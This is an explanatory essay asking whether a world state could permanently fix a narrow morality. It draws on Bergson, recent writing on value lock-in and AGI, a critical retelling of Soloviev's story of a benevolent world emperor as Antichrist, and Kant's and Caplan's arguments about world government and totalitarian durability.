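# Could a world state fix a narrow morality for good? Soloviev's Antichrist, value lock-in and the design of institutions

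## What it would mean for a world state to fix a morality

A world state is a single government with final authority over the whole inhabited world and the force to back it. None has ever existed, though the idea is very old. Lu (2006), in *World government*, finds it in the ambitions of kings, popes and emperors and in the dreams of poets and philosophers. One worry is that the rulers of such a state might permanently impose one moral code, which would settle what courts punish, what schools teach and whose suffering officials take into account. The Russian philosopher Vladimir Soloviev put a benevolent world emperor into a story at the end of the nineteenth century. Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have recently asked, from a different starting point, whether rulers could make such a code last.

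A world state differs from a league of nations or a body of international law in its control of force. Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, defines it by a global monopoly on the legitimate use of force, and he thinks a world state is inevitable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, this makes him something of an outlier, because practically nobody else in these debates supports setting up a coercive, centralised world government.

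In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) uses the broader term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which may be a democracy, a dictatorship, an AI or something else. Its powers include preventing any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and controlling the major features of its domain. A world state that its own generals could overthrow is not a singleton, because the definition includes the power to prevent such threats. Anyone who starts by assuming a singleton has therefore already assumed much of the durability they need to argue for.

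### Forming, fixing and lasting

For a world state to fix a morality permanently, the state must form, its moral code must become fixed, and the code must then resist reversal. The probability of this outcome is the probability that the state forms, times the probability that the code becomes fixed if the state forms, times the probability that the code resists reversal if both have happened. Someone who puts each of these at one half would have to put the outcome at one in eight.

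Keeping the factors apart helps because evidence about one often has no bearing on another. Every would-be conqueror of the world has failed so far, which is a reason to doubt that a world state will form but is little evidence of how long one would last without foreign enemies. How a world state forms may also affect what follows. Nations that joined a federation by treaty would probably insist on a procedure for amending its laws, which a conqueror might leave out.

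The stages don't have to follow one another cleanly. William MacAskill, a philosopher who writes about the very long-term future, points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that a group could begin by only securing its own power, and later start to fix particular laws. So a government with no moral programme could still be on the way to a fixed morality. MacAskill adds that the whole world might instead commit itself to a few minimal moral norms, which then lead to something far more thorough.

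A ruler, a set of laws and a set of values can each last without the others. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass; a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. MacAskill mentions the two queens as examples of rulers who suppressed their rivals' beliefs, but they also show that a monarchy can survive while the creed it enforces is reversed. In the United States, presidents have changed while the liberal values that the founders wrote into the Constitution have survived, in modified but recognisable form, for about two and a half centuries. Laws can also outlast the values behind them, as when a statute's wording stays the same but judges gradually interpret it according to different values.

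MacAskill considers the persistence of values much more important than that of any individual or regime, and this seems right for the question of a fixed morality. If a new dynasty punishes the same acts and teaches the same lessons as the old one, the change of dynasty has not reopened any moral questions. Rulers and laws still matter as means of making values last.

### Closed and open morality

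The idea of a morality closed to change is older than the literature on AI. In *The Two Sources of Morality and Religion* (1932), the French philosopher Henri Bergson distinguished closed morality from open morality. As Ansell-Pearson (2013) explains in *Bergson, Henri*, closed morality consists of impersonal rules and works by pressure, through the habits of command and obedience that a community needs. Open morality works by appeal and appears in an exceptional person whom others want to follow. Bergson's examples were the sages of Greece, the prophets of Israel, the arahants of Buddhism (those who have attained enlightenment) and the Christian saints.

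Bergson used "closed" to mean, first of all, closed around a group. However large a society grows, it includes some people and excludes others, and its duties train its members to stand together against an enemy. As evidence, he pointed out that nations profess a duty to respect every human being's life and property in peacetime, but praise killing, pillage and deceit in war. He concluded that the social duty had been a duty to fellow citizens all along. He also denied that people could move from closed to open morality by extending their love from family to nation to humankind. He thought love of humankind was a different kind of feeling, because love of family and love of country both involve choosing some people over others and love of humankind does not.

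Bergson also contrasts closed and open morality as rest and movement. People who live by a closed morality take its present rules to be final, and when the rules do change, they soon forget that anything changed. Open morality is itself a movement, so nobody can write it down as a finished list of duties. In the societies Bergson described, excluding strangers and treating the rules as final went together. A world state would separate them, because it has no foreigners or external enemies. Its code could cover every human being alive and still leave nobody a way to question it.

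Bergson would hardly have called such a code open, because an empire that spreads until it covers the planet has only enlarged the group and still governs by pressure. But it would have no outsiders, and the outsider is his plainest sign of a closed society, so the word "closed" needs some adjustment here. For a world state, the useful sense is the one about movement, in which a closed morality is a moral code that allows no accepted way of revising it. A code for all humankind may then be closed, while a small nation's code that badly neglects foreigners may be open if citizens can argue against it and get it changed.

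Bergson thought that every opening closes again, as followers turn the example of a saint into rules and the rules into social pressure, but that other such figures arise and the process starts over. Ansell-Pearson notes that he also regarded pure obligation and pure aspiration as limits that no actual society reaches. If Bergson is right, a government could not fix a morality for good just by writing a closed code. It would have to keep preventing people like the saint from appearing or from finding followers.

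Closure in the adjusted sense is a property of a code's rules and does not determine how long the code will last. A closed code can be overthrown in a revolt, or gradually stop guiding what people do while everyone still professes it. A code with a good procedure for revision can last ten thousand years because nobody ever uses the procedure. Durability needs a separate concept, which recent writers have called lock-in.

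### Two definitions of lock-in

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes, meaning events that destroy humanity's long-term potential, by which aspects of the future become locked in. The result may be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave the example of "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has risen to global power. He considers key aspects of a civilisation's future locked in when they have become "almost impossible to change".

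Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in differently in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which is mainly about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make extremely long-lived institutions feasible. A feature of the world becomes locked in when there was notable uncertainty about how it would turn out in the long run, and from then on a much smaller set of outcomes has any serious probability. Global value lock-in applies this to morality. Before it, powerful actors might end up with many different values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. The paper also counts a lock-in that eventually ends, provided that it lasts for at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference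 to how good the long-run future is.

Uncertainty depends on who is uncertain, so they imagine an observer who has watched the histories of millions of civilisations similar to ours. This observer knows vastly more than we do but still has to treat things like the weather and the exact DNA of future people as chance. Someone alive today can be unsure what that observer would predict, so it makes sense to say that an institution has a 50 per cent chance of being very stable, just as a doctor may be unsure whether a patient has the mild or the deadly form of a disease.

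Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not keep Ord's simpler test because it depends on whether some entity has the ability to make the change. Whoever applies the test must first decide which entities count and what options each has, which is often difficult. Their example is a world containing beings whose makers gave them a dislike of certain changes. Such beings might have every practical means of changing their society but would never want to.

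MacAskill has a similar complaint about the word "lock-in", which ordinarily suggests a state that society cannot escape. In some of the cases that worry him most, people with power shape society in a certain way indefinitely, though they could change their views at any time; "it's just that they won't". He calls the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best he knows, but says there is no clear line between "notable" uncertainty and the ordinary kind. He therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". Path-dependence means that a later outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise.

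This definition is looser than the one MacAskill gave three years earlier. *What We Owe the Future*, as quoted in Reason's review *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, describes value lock-in as an event that causes a single value system, or set of systems, "to persist for an extremely long time". The reviewer gives the establishment of a world government as one example. The economist Robin Hanson took the phrase to mean the point at which the values that control actions stop changing, and objected in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that MacAskill was mixing different things together. Under the newer definition, values don't have to stop changing. MacAskill asks us to imagine the United States or China becoming the global hegemon, strong enough to impose its will on all other powers combined. Either country's system of government might change dramatically over the following centuries,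 but its victory could still have determined much about where the world ends up.

Defining lock-in by uncertainty has some odd results. If honest reflection would eventually bring every society to the same morality, a world state that adopted this morality would lock in nothing, because the outcome was never in doubt. Lock-in also does not require a state. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count human extinction as lock-in, as well as a future in which independent groups of colonists leave for space in different directions and make coordination impossible from then on. A more serious drawback, which they admit, is that their definition does not distinguish a rash individual who fixes a first guess about the good society from a thoughtful people who have reflected for so long that they are unlikely to change their minds, though they remain willing to.

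### A dictator, a constitution and a contented people

A world dictator who enforces one moral code and could repeal it tomorrow illustrates the difference between the two definitions. Whether the code is "almost impossible to change" depends entirely on whether we count the dictator's power, because the dictator could change it easily and the subjects could not. The other definition depends on how likely the ruler is to relent, and over long periods even a small chance is enough to undo the lock-in. If this dictator and every successor had a one in a hundred chance of relenting each year, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that one of them would relent within a century. For the code to have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a million years, the yearly chance would have to be about one in ten million.

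A dictator who could relent is therefore some way from locking in a morality, unless something special makes relenting extremely improbable. MacAskill grants that a dictator might cede power or reflect at length, but gives two reasons not to count on it. People who hold this kind of power may well want to entrench it. He also thinks that moral progress often needs open debate, in which people feel some pressure to justify their views, and a dictator need never face an opposing argument. These are good reasons to lower the estimated probability that a dictator relents, but they come nowhere near showing that it is one in ten million.

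Suppose a world constitution sets out a moral code and contains a workable amendment procedure that nobody ever uses. By Ord's test, the code is not locked in if we go by the text, because a legislature has the power to change it. It may be locked in if we go by politics and no majority for an amendment can ever form. By the test of uncertainty, it is locked in if an informed observer would confidently predict that no amendment will come. Yet it is not a closed morality, since an accepted way of revising it exists. The drawback of the definition matters most here, because the procedure may go unused for quite different reasons. In one world people might debate the code in every generation and still agree with it, while in another they have forgotten that they may object. The code is equally predictable in both worlds, but most people would find the second more alarming.

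Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that an institution can be stable against some things and not others. It might withstand coups, bribery and slow corruption, but still change in response to a democratic vote or the results of moral reflection. They think this kind of stability could plausibly be good. We can therefore ask what could still change a durable moral code, and whether argument is among those things.

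The hardest case is a population that approves of its code because somebody designed it to. MacAskill expects that most of the beings created after AGI will be AIs, whose makers can choose their preferences, and that parents may one day be able to choose their children's. A dictator would not need to watch or threaten such a population, and might not be necessary at all if each generation built its own moral views into the next. This world would fit Ord's typology, which includes dystopias that most of their inhabitants want, but his test for lock-in works badly here. Everybody is free to change the code, so by one count this world is the easiest of the three to reform. By the other definition it is the most firmly locked in, because nobody with any power is at all likely to adopt different values.

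In the other two cases, it is still useful to ask who has the power to act, because the answer shows where a change could begin. Reformers could try to persuade the dictator under the dictatorship, or petition the legislature under the constitution. In the designed population, they could talk to billions of people, but the designers have already settled how those people will respond. The people do want the code, but their consent is no evidence that it is good, because they would have consented to any code the designers picked.

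## Soloviev's story of a benevolent world emperor

The world emperor in Vladimir Soloviev's *A Short Story of the Anti-Christ* gives his subjects peace, food and entertainment. Nearly all of them are glad to have him, so he has no need to design them. The story comes at the end of *War, Progress, and the End of History* (1915), Alexander Bakshy's English translation of Soloviev's book of conversations. The emperor is the Antichrist, who in Christian tradition is an impostor claiming Christ's place shortly before the end of the world. Soloviev also made him a vegetarian and a successful social reformer.

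### A philosopher who had wanted a world theocracy

Soloviev (1853–1900) was the son of a Moscow historian. Andrzej Walicki reports wide agreement that he was the greatest Russian philosopher of the nineteenth century (*Solov'ëv, Vladimir Sergeevich (1853–1900)*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998). After revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II in 1881, Soloviev publicly asked for mercy for the assassins. The authorities stopped him from lecturing in public, and he gave up his university post. From then on he worked as an independent writer, arguing for religious toleration and fair treatment of Russia's minorities under what he called "censorship's terror" (Wozniuk, *Vladimir S. Soloviev*, 2013).

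In the 1880s Soloviev hoped for a world theocracy in which the Christian churches would reunite, with Russia accepting the primacy of the Pope, and the existing states would become a Kingdom of God on earth. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he dropped this plan in the early 1890s and took up a liberal philosophy of law. In *The Justification of the Good* (1897), he was still confident about progress. *Apocalypse as a Revelation of Meaning* (Kovelman, 2024) quotes a passage from the book where Soloviev says that fear of war had become the main motive of international politics, and that no government would dare to admit to plans of conquest.

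By 1899 Soloviev no longer trusted either a Christian state or secular progress to rid the world of evil. Bakshy remarks in his preface that the story of the emperor's reign attacks Soloviev's former hopes. Bakshy also thought the book unfairly made a scapegoat of Leo Tolstoy, the novelist who preached non-resistance to evil, when there was something of the Antichrist in Soloviev's system too.

Sources differ on the dates. Soloviev says that he wrote the first conversation in a few days in the spring of 1899, while abroad, and the other two after he returned to Russia. The part about the Antichrist was also a conversation at first, but friends persuaded him that jokes and interruptions did not suit the subject, so he turned it into a manuscript that one of the speakers reads aloud. He read the story to a packed hall in St Petersburg in February 1900, on the 26th according to Smith's *Vladimir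 Soloviev and the spiritualization of matter* (2011), or on the 27th according to a passage that Kovelman quotes. He dated the preface Easter 1900. The preface to another early translation, Solovyof's *War and Christianity*, says he published the book that Easter, "the year before his death", but he died the same summer, on 31 July by the Russian calendar. The conversations therefore came out in 1899 and 1900, and the complete book in 1900.

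### The master who only gives orders

Five Russians meet in the garden of a villa by the Mediterranean. A General defends the soldier's calling, and a Politician puts his faith in diplomacy and the spread of European culture. A young Prince shares Tolstoy's views, a Lady asks questions, and Mr. Z speaks for Soloviev. Soloviev writes in his preface that he fully accepts Mr. Z's position, but that the General and the Politician are each partly right. He makes no such allowance for the Prince. Harper's *Solov'ëv and the Eternal Struggle with Evil* (2011) describes the Prince as a barely disguised Tolstoy, and attributes the cartoonish portrait to Soloviev's bitterness that Tolstoy had turned down his proposal to work together.

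Soloviev is harsher still in the preface, where he describes a peasant sect in eastern Russia. Its members drilled a hole in a wall of the house, put their mouths to it and prayed, "My house, my hole, do save me!" He writes that they were mad but at least called the hole a hole, while people who preach Christianity without the risen Christ worship something just as empty and call it the Gospel.

Just before the story, the Prince explains that by the Kingdom of God he means the state of people who act only on their conscience and so carry out God's will. Mr. Z replies that conscience can only forbid, like the inner voice of Socrates, which warned him off certain actions but never told him what to do. My conscience may forbid me to ignore a neighbour in need, but I have to use reason to work out how to help. I can use reason equally well for a bad purpose, such as feeding a hungry man to make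 him my accomplice in a fraud. Mr. Z concludes that people also need what he calls "the inspiration of good", a direct action of goodness on and within a person. The Prince's morality has no room for this inspiration, because its rules are fixed once and for all and are the same for everybody. Bergson's closed and open morality differ in much the same way.

Mr. Z then questions the Prince's picture of God as a landowner who lives abroad and sends hired men to work in his vineyard. He grants that this master demands good things, but asks how it follows that the master himself is good. Ivan the Terrible demanded the highest moral heroism when he wrote to Prince Kurbsky that Kurbsky should have accepted a martyr's death without resisting, yet Ivan was the torturer. Mr. Z argues that a master who imposes duties but never does anything good has given no evidence of goodness and may be an impostor.

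The Prince asks in return what good deed Mr. Z's own God has done that could not equally be credited to the other master. Mr. Z offers only one, the resurrection of Christ. He has argued that death is the extreme form of evil and cancels every moral victory. Even if Socrates had reformed all of Athens, he and everyone he reformed would still have died. The Prince calls the resurrection mythology. Mr. Z answers that the Prince also believes, without proof, that good will triumph over evil, and has no reason to assume that the power of good stops at death.

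The example of Ivan is convincing without any Christian premise, since a ruler can proclaim an excellent code and be a bad man. The step to the resurrection is much weaker, because someone can consistently expect kindness to spread in human affairs without expecting it to help against the decay of the body. Mr. Z's demand for deeds is also too easy to satisfy, since the emperor in the story does a great deal of good by stopping wars and feeding the hungry. The emperor is more like the man who gives food to recruit an accomplice than like Ivan, who gave nothing.

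### From a weak union to a world monarchy

In Soloviev's imagined twentieth century, Japan puts its dynasty on the throne of China and unites East Asia under the banner of "Pan-Mongolism". Its armies overrun Russia, defeat Germany with French help and then turn on the French. England buys the invaders off with a billion pounds. Europe spends half a century under Asian rule, until secret societies organise an uprising across the continent. National governments lose much of their importance, because an international organisation has defeated the invaders after separate states failed to. Twenty-first-century Europe becomes a union of more or less democratic nations, the United States of Europe.

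The future emperor is thirty-three and already famous as a thinker, writer and politician. He is generous and ascetic and believes in God, but loves only himself. He reasons that Christ was his forerunner, a moralist who divided people into good and evil, and that he will unite them by giving them benefits that both groups need. He waits for God to confirm this, but no sign comes. Then it occurs to him that Christ might be alive, and in rage and despair he throws himself off a cliff. An unknown force throws him back. A glowing figure with a voice like a gramophone's calls him its son, promises to help him and asks for nothing in return.

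The next day he starts writing *The Open Way to the Universal Peace and Well-being*, a book that solves every problem. It combines respect for ancient traditions with radical politics, and complete individualism with devotion to the common good. Readers of every persuasion can accept all of it without correcting their one-sided views. It sells millions of copies. Some pious readers ask why the name of Christ never appears in it, and other Christians reply that it is full of the Christian spirit and that this is enough.

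Meanwhile the European union is close to breaking up, and the danger now comes from quarrels between political and social parties. The union's council cannot agree and has little executive power, some of its members are making separate agreements, and another war seems likely. The leading politicians, who are Freemasons, decide to give one person considerable authority. Their candidate, secretly a member of their order, is an artillery expert and a rich capitalist with friends among financiers and soldiers. A congress in Berlin elects him president for life almost unanimously. He then sets out his programme so brilliantly that the delegates make him Roman Emperor without a vote.

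In his first manifesto he promises eternal peace and says that no power will dare to say "War" when he says "Peace". He claims to command a force stronger than all other powers combined, which would already make him a hegemon. Strong parties form outside Europe, especially in America, and make their governments join the union under his authority. A few small states and tribes in remote parts of Asia and Africa stay out. He marches against them with a small, picked army, from East Asia to Morocco, and subdues them without much bloodshed. He appoints loyal local nobles with a European education as viceroys, completing his world state within a year.

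In Soloviev's story, force comes last, when only the weak are left to resist. He gives one sentence to America's accession, which a sceptic would most want him to explain.

### Universal satiety

In his second year the emperor announces that nobody can enjoy peace while threatened with poverty. By then he controls the world's money and enormous landholdings, though Soloviev does not explain how he acquired them. He uses them to end hunger in a way that pleases the poor without much hurting the rich. Everyone receives according to their ability, and each ability is rewarded according to its work and merit. Soloviev calls the result "the equality of universal satiety".

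The emperor is also kind to animals. He eats no meat, bans vivisection, has slaughterhouses strictly supervised and encourages animal protection societies. But his well-fed subjects also want amusement, as Roman crowds wanted circuses after bread. In the third year, a magician called Apollonius arrives from the East. He is a Catholic bishop who has mastered Western science and Eastern mysticism, and he can draw lightning from the sky. He hails the emperor as the true son of God, and the people can now enjoy endless miracles.

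Only about forty-five million Christians are left, but nearly all of them are sincere. Tired of wars and revolutions, they have watched the new reign with hope, and some with enthusiasm. Apollonius makes many of them uneasy, and they begin to reread what the Bible says about the Antichrist. The emperor notices, and early in his fourth year he invites representatives of all the churches to a congress in Jerusalem, his new capital. More than three thousand attend.

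He asks them what they value most in Christianity, so that he can support it. They cannot agree on an answer, so he makes each church a separate offer. Many Catholics, he says, prize spiritual authority. The Pope has been living in exile in St Petersburg, and the emperor restores him to his throne in Rome, with every privilege that earlier emperors granted. For the Orthodox, who prize sacred tradition, he will found a museum of Christian archaeology in Constantinople, and he asks them to choose a committee to bring modern customs closer to those of their church. For the Protestants, who prize the free study of scripture, he will set up a research institute with one and a half million marks a year. In return, he asks only that they sincerely recognise him as their leader. He asks those who do to come up and sit with him on the platform, and most of each group goes up.

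Pope Peter II, the Orthodox Elder John and the Protestant Professor Pauli stay in their seats with a few followers. The emperor asks in a pained voice what else he can do for such strange people. John answers that they value Christ himself above all. He says they will gladly accept the emperor's gifts if he declares that Jesus Christ is the Son of God, who rose from the dead and will come again. The emperor says nothing, and his face becomes distorted. John cries out that the emperor is the Antichrist, and a thunderbolt, evidently the work of Apollonius, strikes John dead. The emperor has his secretaries record that the council has recognised him unanimously. Peter objects, excommunicates him and dies in the same way as John.

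Pauli draws up a resolution to break off all contact with the emperor and wait for Christ in the desert. The emperor lets the dissenters live, but forbids them to settle in any inhabited place, in case they "disturb and tempt" simple people. The cardinals then elect Apollonius pope, and the remaining Orthodox and Protestant delegates sign a union of all the churches. Apollonius celebrates by throwing the crowd fireworks that turn into certificates forgiving all sins, including future ones.

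A few nights later Pauli and nine companions steal the two bodies back, and John and Peter return to life. The three leaders then unite their churches on a dark hillside near Jericho, with John and Pauli accepting Peter as their head. Soloviev evidently still wanted the reunion he had worked for in the 1880s, but he had stopped expecting a state to bring it about.

The manuscript breaks off there, and Mr. Z tells the rest from memory. The Jews have accepted the emperor as their Messiah because he secretly spread a rumour that he would make Israel ruler of the world. Then they discover that he is not circumcised, and the whole nation rises against him. He orders the death of all disobedient Jews and Christians, and his forces massacre tens of thousands. A Jewish army of a million takes Jerusalem and traps him in his palace, but he escapes with the help of Apollonius's magic and returns with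 a vast army of pagans. Before the battle begins, an earthquake opens a volcano under the Dead Sea, and a lake of fire swallows the emperor, the magician and all their troops. Christ descends, and the people whom the emperor executed rise and reign with him for a thousand years.

### A closed code and a short reign

The emperor's morality is broad and kind. It covers all of humanity and many animals, and he pays for scholars to study the Bible without restriction. Elder John does not object to the reforms and is willing to accept more gifts. But the moral code is closed to change because nobody may judge its author. John and Peter die for asking whether the emperor answers to anyone above him, and the others go into the desert for the same reason.

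Only the emperor can revise the code. His world state has no outsiders until his decree drives the dissenters out of every town. The decree also keeps people like Elder John away from anyone who might follow their example.

The order in which Soloviev's characters come to consent is worth taking seriously even without his theology. Fear of war makes the politicians accept a strong executive. The emperor then provides peace and food before he asks his subjects for anything personal, so refusing him later looks ungrateful, and by then he holds all the power. At the congress he offers each church something it has good reason to want without asking it to give up a doctrine, so its members can believe they have lost nothing. The members also have to choose in public, which makes it harder to stay seated as the platform fills up. One theologian who has already gone up feels so uncomfortable that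 he jumps down and hobbles back to Pauli.

This kind of consent is poor evidence that the code is right, because hardly anyone has had to think about it. Readers of *The Open Way* keep their old opinions, and the old quarrels between the churches continue. The Catholics on the platform are already proud of their seats, and when the Orthodox join them, they eye the Catholics with suspicion.

The method also has a weakness, because the emperor tells different groups different things about himself. When the Jews find out that he has deceived them, their devotion turns to hatred in a day. Soloviev makes little of this, but a ruler who wins each group by a separate promise has to keep the groups from comparing promises, which should get harder the longer he reigns.

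The story is no evidence about whether such a state would last. The empire survives for about four years, has no plan for a successor and ends because God has decided that it should. Mr. Z says that the drama "has been all written long ago" and that nobody may alter it. Leaving out the miracles does not help much. Without Apollonius's magic, the Jewish army would probably have captured the emperor in Jerusalem, but without the earthquake, his new army would probably have crushed the rebels. Soloviev therefore offers an account of how a world state might form and how its morality might become closed, but anyone who fears that it would be permanent has to argue for that separately.

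### The prejudices in the plot

Racial fear of Asia drives the opening. Soloviev writes of the "imitative Japanese", "Chinese cunning" and "Asiatic barbarians", and presents the slaughter of Asian soldiers and the "annihilation and expulsion" of Asian workers as a triumph. He admits in the preface that he invented details of the invasion, but he considers the conflict itself nearly certain and wants the prospect of it to unite the nations of Europe. Wozniuk points out that Soloviev had warned in 1890 of a "Sinicization" of Europe, by which he meant that Europeans were abandoning universal love in favour of material prosperity and loyalty to their own kind. Wozniuk reads this as criticism of Europe, not China. Even so, the term names a vice after a whole civilisation, and in the story the supposed threat has become an invading army.

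The Masonic conspiracy is another prejudice the plot relies on, since it explains why the politicians agree on one man and trust him. The treatment of the Jews is more mixed. They help to prepare the emperor's success and are delighted by the thought of ruling the world, both antisemitic stereotypes. When they revolt, their enemies are surprised to find that the Jews live by faith and not by "calculations and aspirations of Mammon". Soloviev means this as praise, but the surprise depends on the old slander about Jews and money. He himself defended the Jews publicly, in a country where, as Smith notes, aggressive antisemitism was routine.

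Without the invasion and the Masons, the plot still has a union afraid of civil war, an extremely popular candidate and foreign parties that want to join him. These could arise in many countries, and the account of consent at the congress does not depend on the prejudices.

### Self-portrait, prophecy or warning

Smith observes that the emperor shares the virtues Soloviev was known for, vegetarianism and limitless giving, but in the emperor they hide an empty heart. The emperor's church policy also looks like a parody of Soloviev's, since he restores the Pope and gets the Orthodox and the Protestants to sign a union. Smith reads the story as part of Soloviev's long struggle with counterfeit good, not as a turn against ethical living. Soloviev feared counterfeit good because it could look almost exactly like real good. After the reading in St Petersburg, he told the audience that the Antichrist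 would be "Christ turned inside out", and that evil had to show itself from its best side before it could be justly condemned.

Other scholars connect the emperor, whom many in the story call a superman, with Friedrich Nietzsche. *A Short Story about the Übermensch* (2003) treats the tale as a response to Nietzsche's Übermensch, a higher type of human being. Kovelman reports a similar reading by Vladimir Kantor, who thinks Soloviev first laughed at this idea and later recognised the Antichrist in it. Soloviev believed a true superman would fight death rather than the weak.

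Readers disagree about whether Soloviev meant to predict anything. Harper's criticises those, such as Cardinal Biffi and Pope Benedict XVI, who treat the story as a forecast of the end of the world, and says that its real purpose was to show the limits of a secular outlook that dismisses evil. This seems only half right. Soloviev did want to make that point, but he also told his audience that such an ending was inevitable, and in the preface he treats the coming of the Antichrist as certain. Admirers have since credited him with foreseeing the European Union, the state of Israel and the rise of China. Such a list is easy to compile if it omits the predictions that failed, such as the Asian army in Paris.

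The philosopher Igor Evlampiev, whom Kovelman discusses, accuses Soloviev of hopeless fatalism, because Soloviev had once seen free human action as the source of history and now made everything depend on a script. Kovelman disagrees, arguing that a divine plan leaves people free to resist, and that a few Christians and the whole Jewish nation do so. But their resistance does not bring the emperor down, so Evlampiev has a point about what human action can achieve in the story.

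A more practical objection is that the story could lead readers to distrust good deeds. The historian Georgy Fedotov complained in 1926 that some Russian Christians had come to distrust goodness. Kovelman explains that they had seen atheist revolutionaries who were generous, despised money and would sacrifice themselves for others, and took this virtue for the glow of the Antichrist. Musolov (2011), in *Соловьевский антихрист как литературно-философский персонаж*, treats the emperor as a weapon in an ideological struggle and finds that his description coincides with later portrayals of the Russian intelligentsia. Fedotov's worry also applies to world politics. If feeding the hungry and preventing war can be signs of the Antichrist, a reader who already dislikes some international project can hold its good results against it. The story gives readers little help in telling an honest reformer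 from a false one, beyond the test of whether he will let anyone judge him.

The critic Irina Rodnyanskaya defended Soloviev against Fedotov a century after the book appeared. In her reading, which Kovelman also reports, the danger begins with the Politician's ideal of a state that only keeps order and no longer believes in itself. Such states eventually dissolve peacefully and make way for a universal empire, whose power over personal conscience exceeds that of any earlier autocracy. The technology investor Peter Thiel has also recently used the story to warn against world government.

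## The view that a world state is the greater danger

Thiel's warning belongs to a much older line of argument, most of which doesn't rely on the idea of an Antichrist. Immanuel Kant made the main objection to a world state in 1795, in the *First Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace*. He wrote that international law presupposes many independent states living side by side. He granted that such states are in a condition of war unless a federation keeps them from fighting. But he thought even that condition was better than merging them all under one superior power, because laws lose force as their territory grows. He argued that a universal monarchy would be a "soulless despotism" that stifled the seeds of good and then fell into anarchy.

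Kant therefore feared both the rule of a world monarch and its collapse. If he was right about the collapse, such a monarch could do terrible damage but could not fix a morality for good. He expected the collapse because the territory would be too large to govern, which made sense when orders travelled by horse and ship. A government that can reach every village instantly might remain despotic without collapsing into anarchy, which would make a world state more dangerous than Kant thought.

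Kant thought every ruler would like to secure peace by ruling the whole world, and that nature prevents this by dividing peoples by language and religion. These differences cause hatred and give pretexts for war, but he expected civilisation to bring peoples closer to agreement on principles while they stayed separate. He wanted a peace kept by strong powers that compete and hold each other in balance, rather than a despot's peace, which comes from weakening everyone in "the burial ground of freedom".

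Kant did not want nations to keep different moralities, however. In a footnote he calls "difference of religion" as strange an expression as "different moralities", because he believed that a single religion was valid for everyone beneath all the scriptures and historical faiths. He did not object to humanity ending up with one morality, provided that no single power brought this about.

Kant also argued that even a race of devils could run a decent state if they were intelligent, because a good constitution makes selfish people check each other. A world constitution could presumably do the same. Friedrich Schlegel replied in 1796 that an international state need not fuse existing states into one (*Essay on the Concept of Republicanism*). Kant's best answer would again be that laws weaken with distance, and much of his case therefore depends on that one premise.

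### Succession and free neighbours

The economist Bryan Caplan came to nearly the opposite conclusion about collapse in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He defines a totalitarian government as one that tries to remake human nature, with an all-embracing ideology and police terror. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but none of the main ones lasted very long. Caplan asks whether they were bound to end so soon or whether that was luck.

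Caplan begins with how these regimes ended. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, where Hitler had no serious opposition. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Communist rule was very secure while millions were starving, and reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan concludes that new leaders, rather than poor results, brought these systems down. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands. Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of control, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Caplan thinks it could have survived if the Politburo had considered only hard-liners for the top job.

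Caplan argues that the successors lost their faith because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. A regime can limit its future leaders' exposure to foreign ideas for a few generations by closing its borders, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But totalitarian countries are bad at learning, and without ideas from abroad they hardly learn at all, so their rivals eventually become strong enough to overthrow them at little risk.

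A world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no freer country to compare with their own, and its economy and science could stagnate without any rival overtaking them. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help, because "Avoid all change" is an easier rule for rulers to apply than working out which changes are dangerous. A few totalitarian superstates, like the three in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as secure, as long as none of them liberalised or split up. New technology might also help rulers choose loyal successors or live long enough not to need any.

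The argument is ingenious but rests on very few cases. Caplan says that the collapse of the Soviet bloc basically counts as one observation. He may also overstate the neighbours' influence. Khrushchev readmitted many of Stalin's victims to the Party, which suggests a domestic motive, since terror kills officials too and a new leader can win their support by stopping it. That motive would still exist in a world state. But Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's system, and a successor who only ends the killing may leave the official morality unchanged.

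The argument also applies less well to a kind government. Caplan says that ordinary authoritarian regimes, which don't try to remake their citizens, have been quite durable even alongside free countries. Many provide reasonable prosperity, so their officials can travel without becoming very disillusioned. An emperor like Soloviev's, who has fed everyone, would also have little to fear from comparisons with other countries. He might last a long time, but the abolition of foreign countries would be less of the reason.

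### A guess of five per cent

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He admits that the estimate involves guesswork, and gives it mainly because explicit numbers make disagreements clearer.

He lowers the probability to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall during the thousand years, and raises it to 25 per cent if the number falls to one. He can therefore give unification at most a one in five chance, because a quarter of anything higher would exceed his overall estimate of 5 per cent. The gap between the two figures shows how much weight he gives to the existence of other countries, but it is untested because nobody has observed a world government. A thousand years is also short by the standard of *AGI and Lock-in*, which requires millions of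 years.

Caplan thinks a world state would probably form without conquest. He notes that western and central Europe have gone perhaps halfway to a regional government this way, and he imagines rival blocs forming elsewhere and eventually merging. Shared problems could speed this up. For example, countries might sign a single environmental treaty, put pressure on those that stayed out, and set up an agency that ended up running much of their domestic policy.

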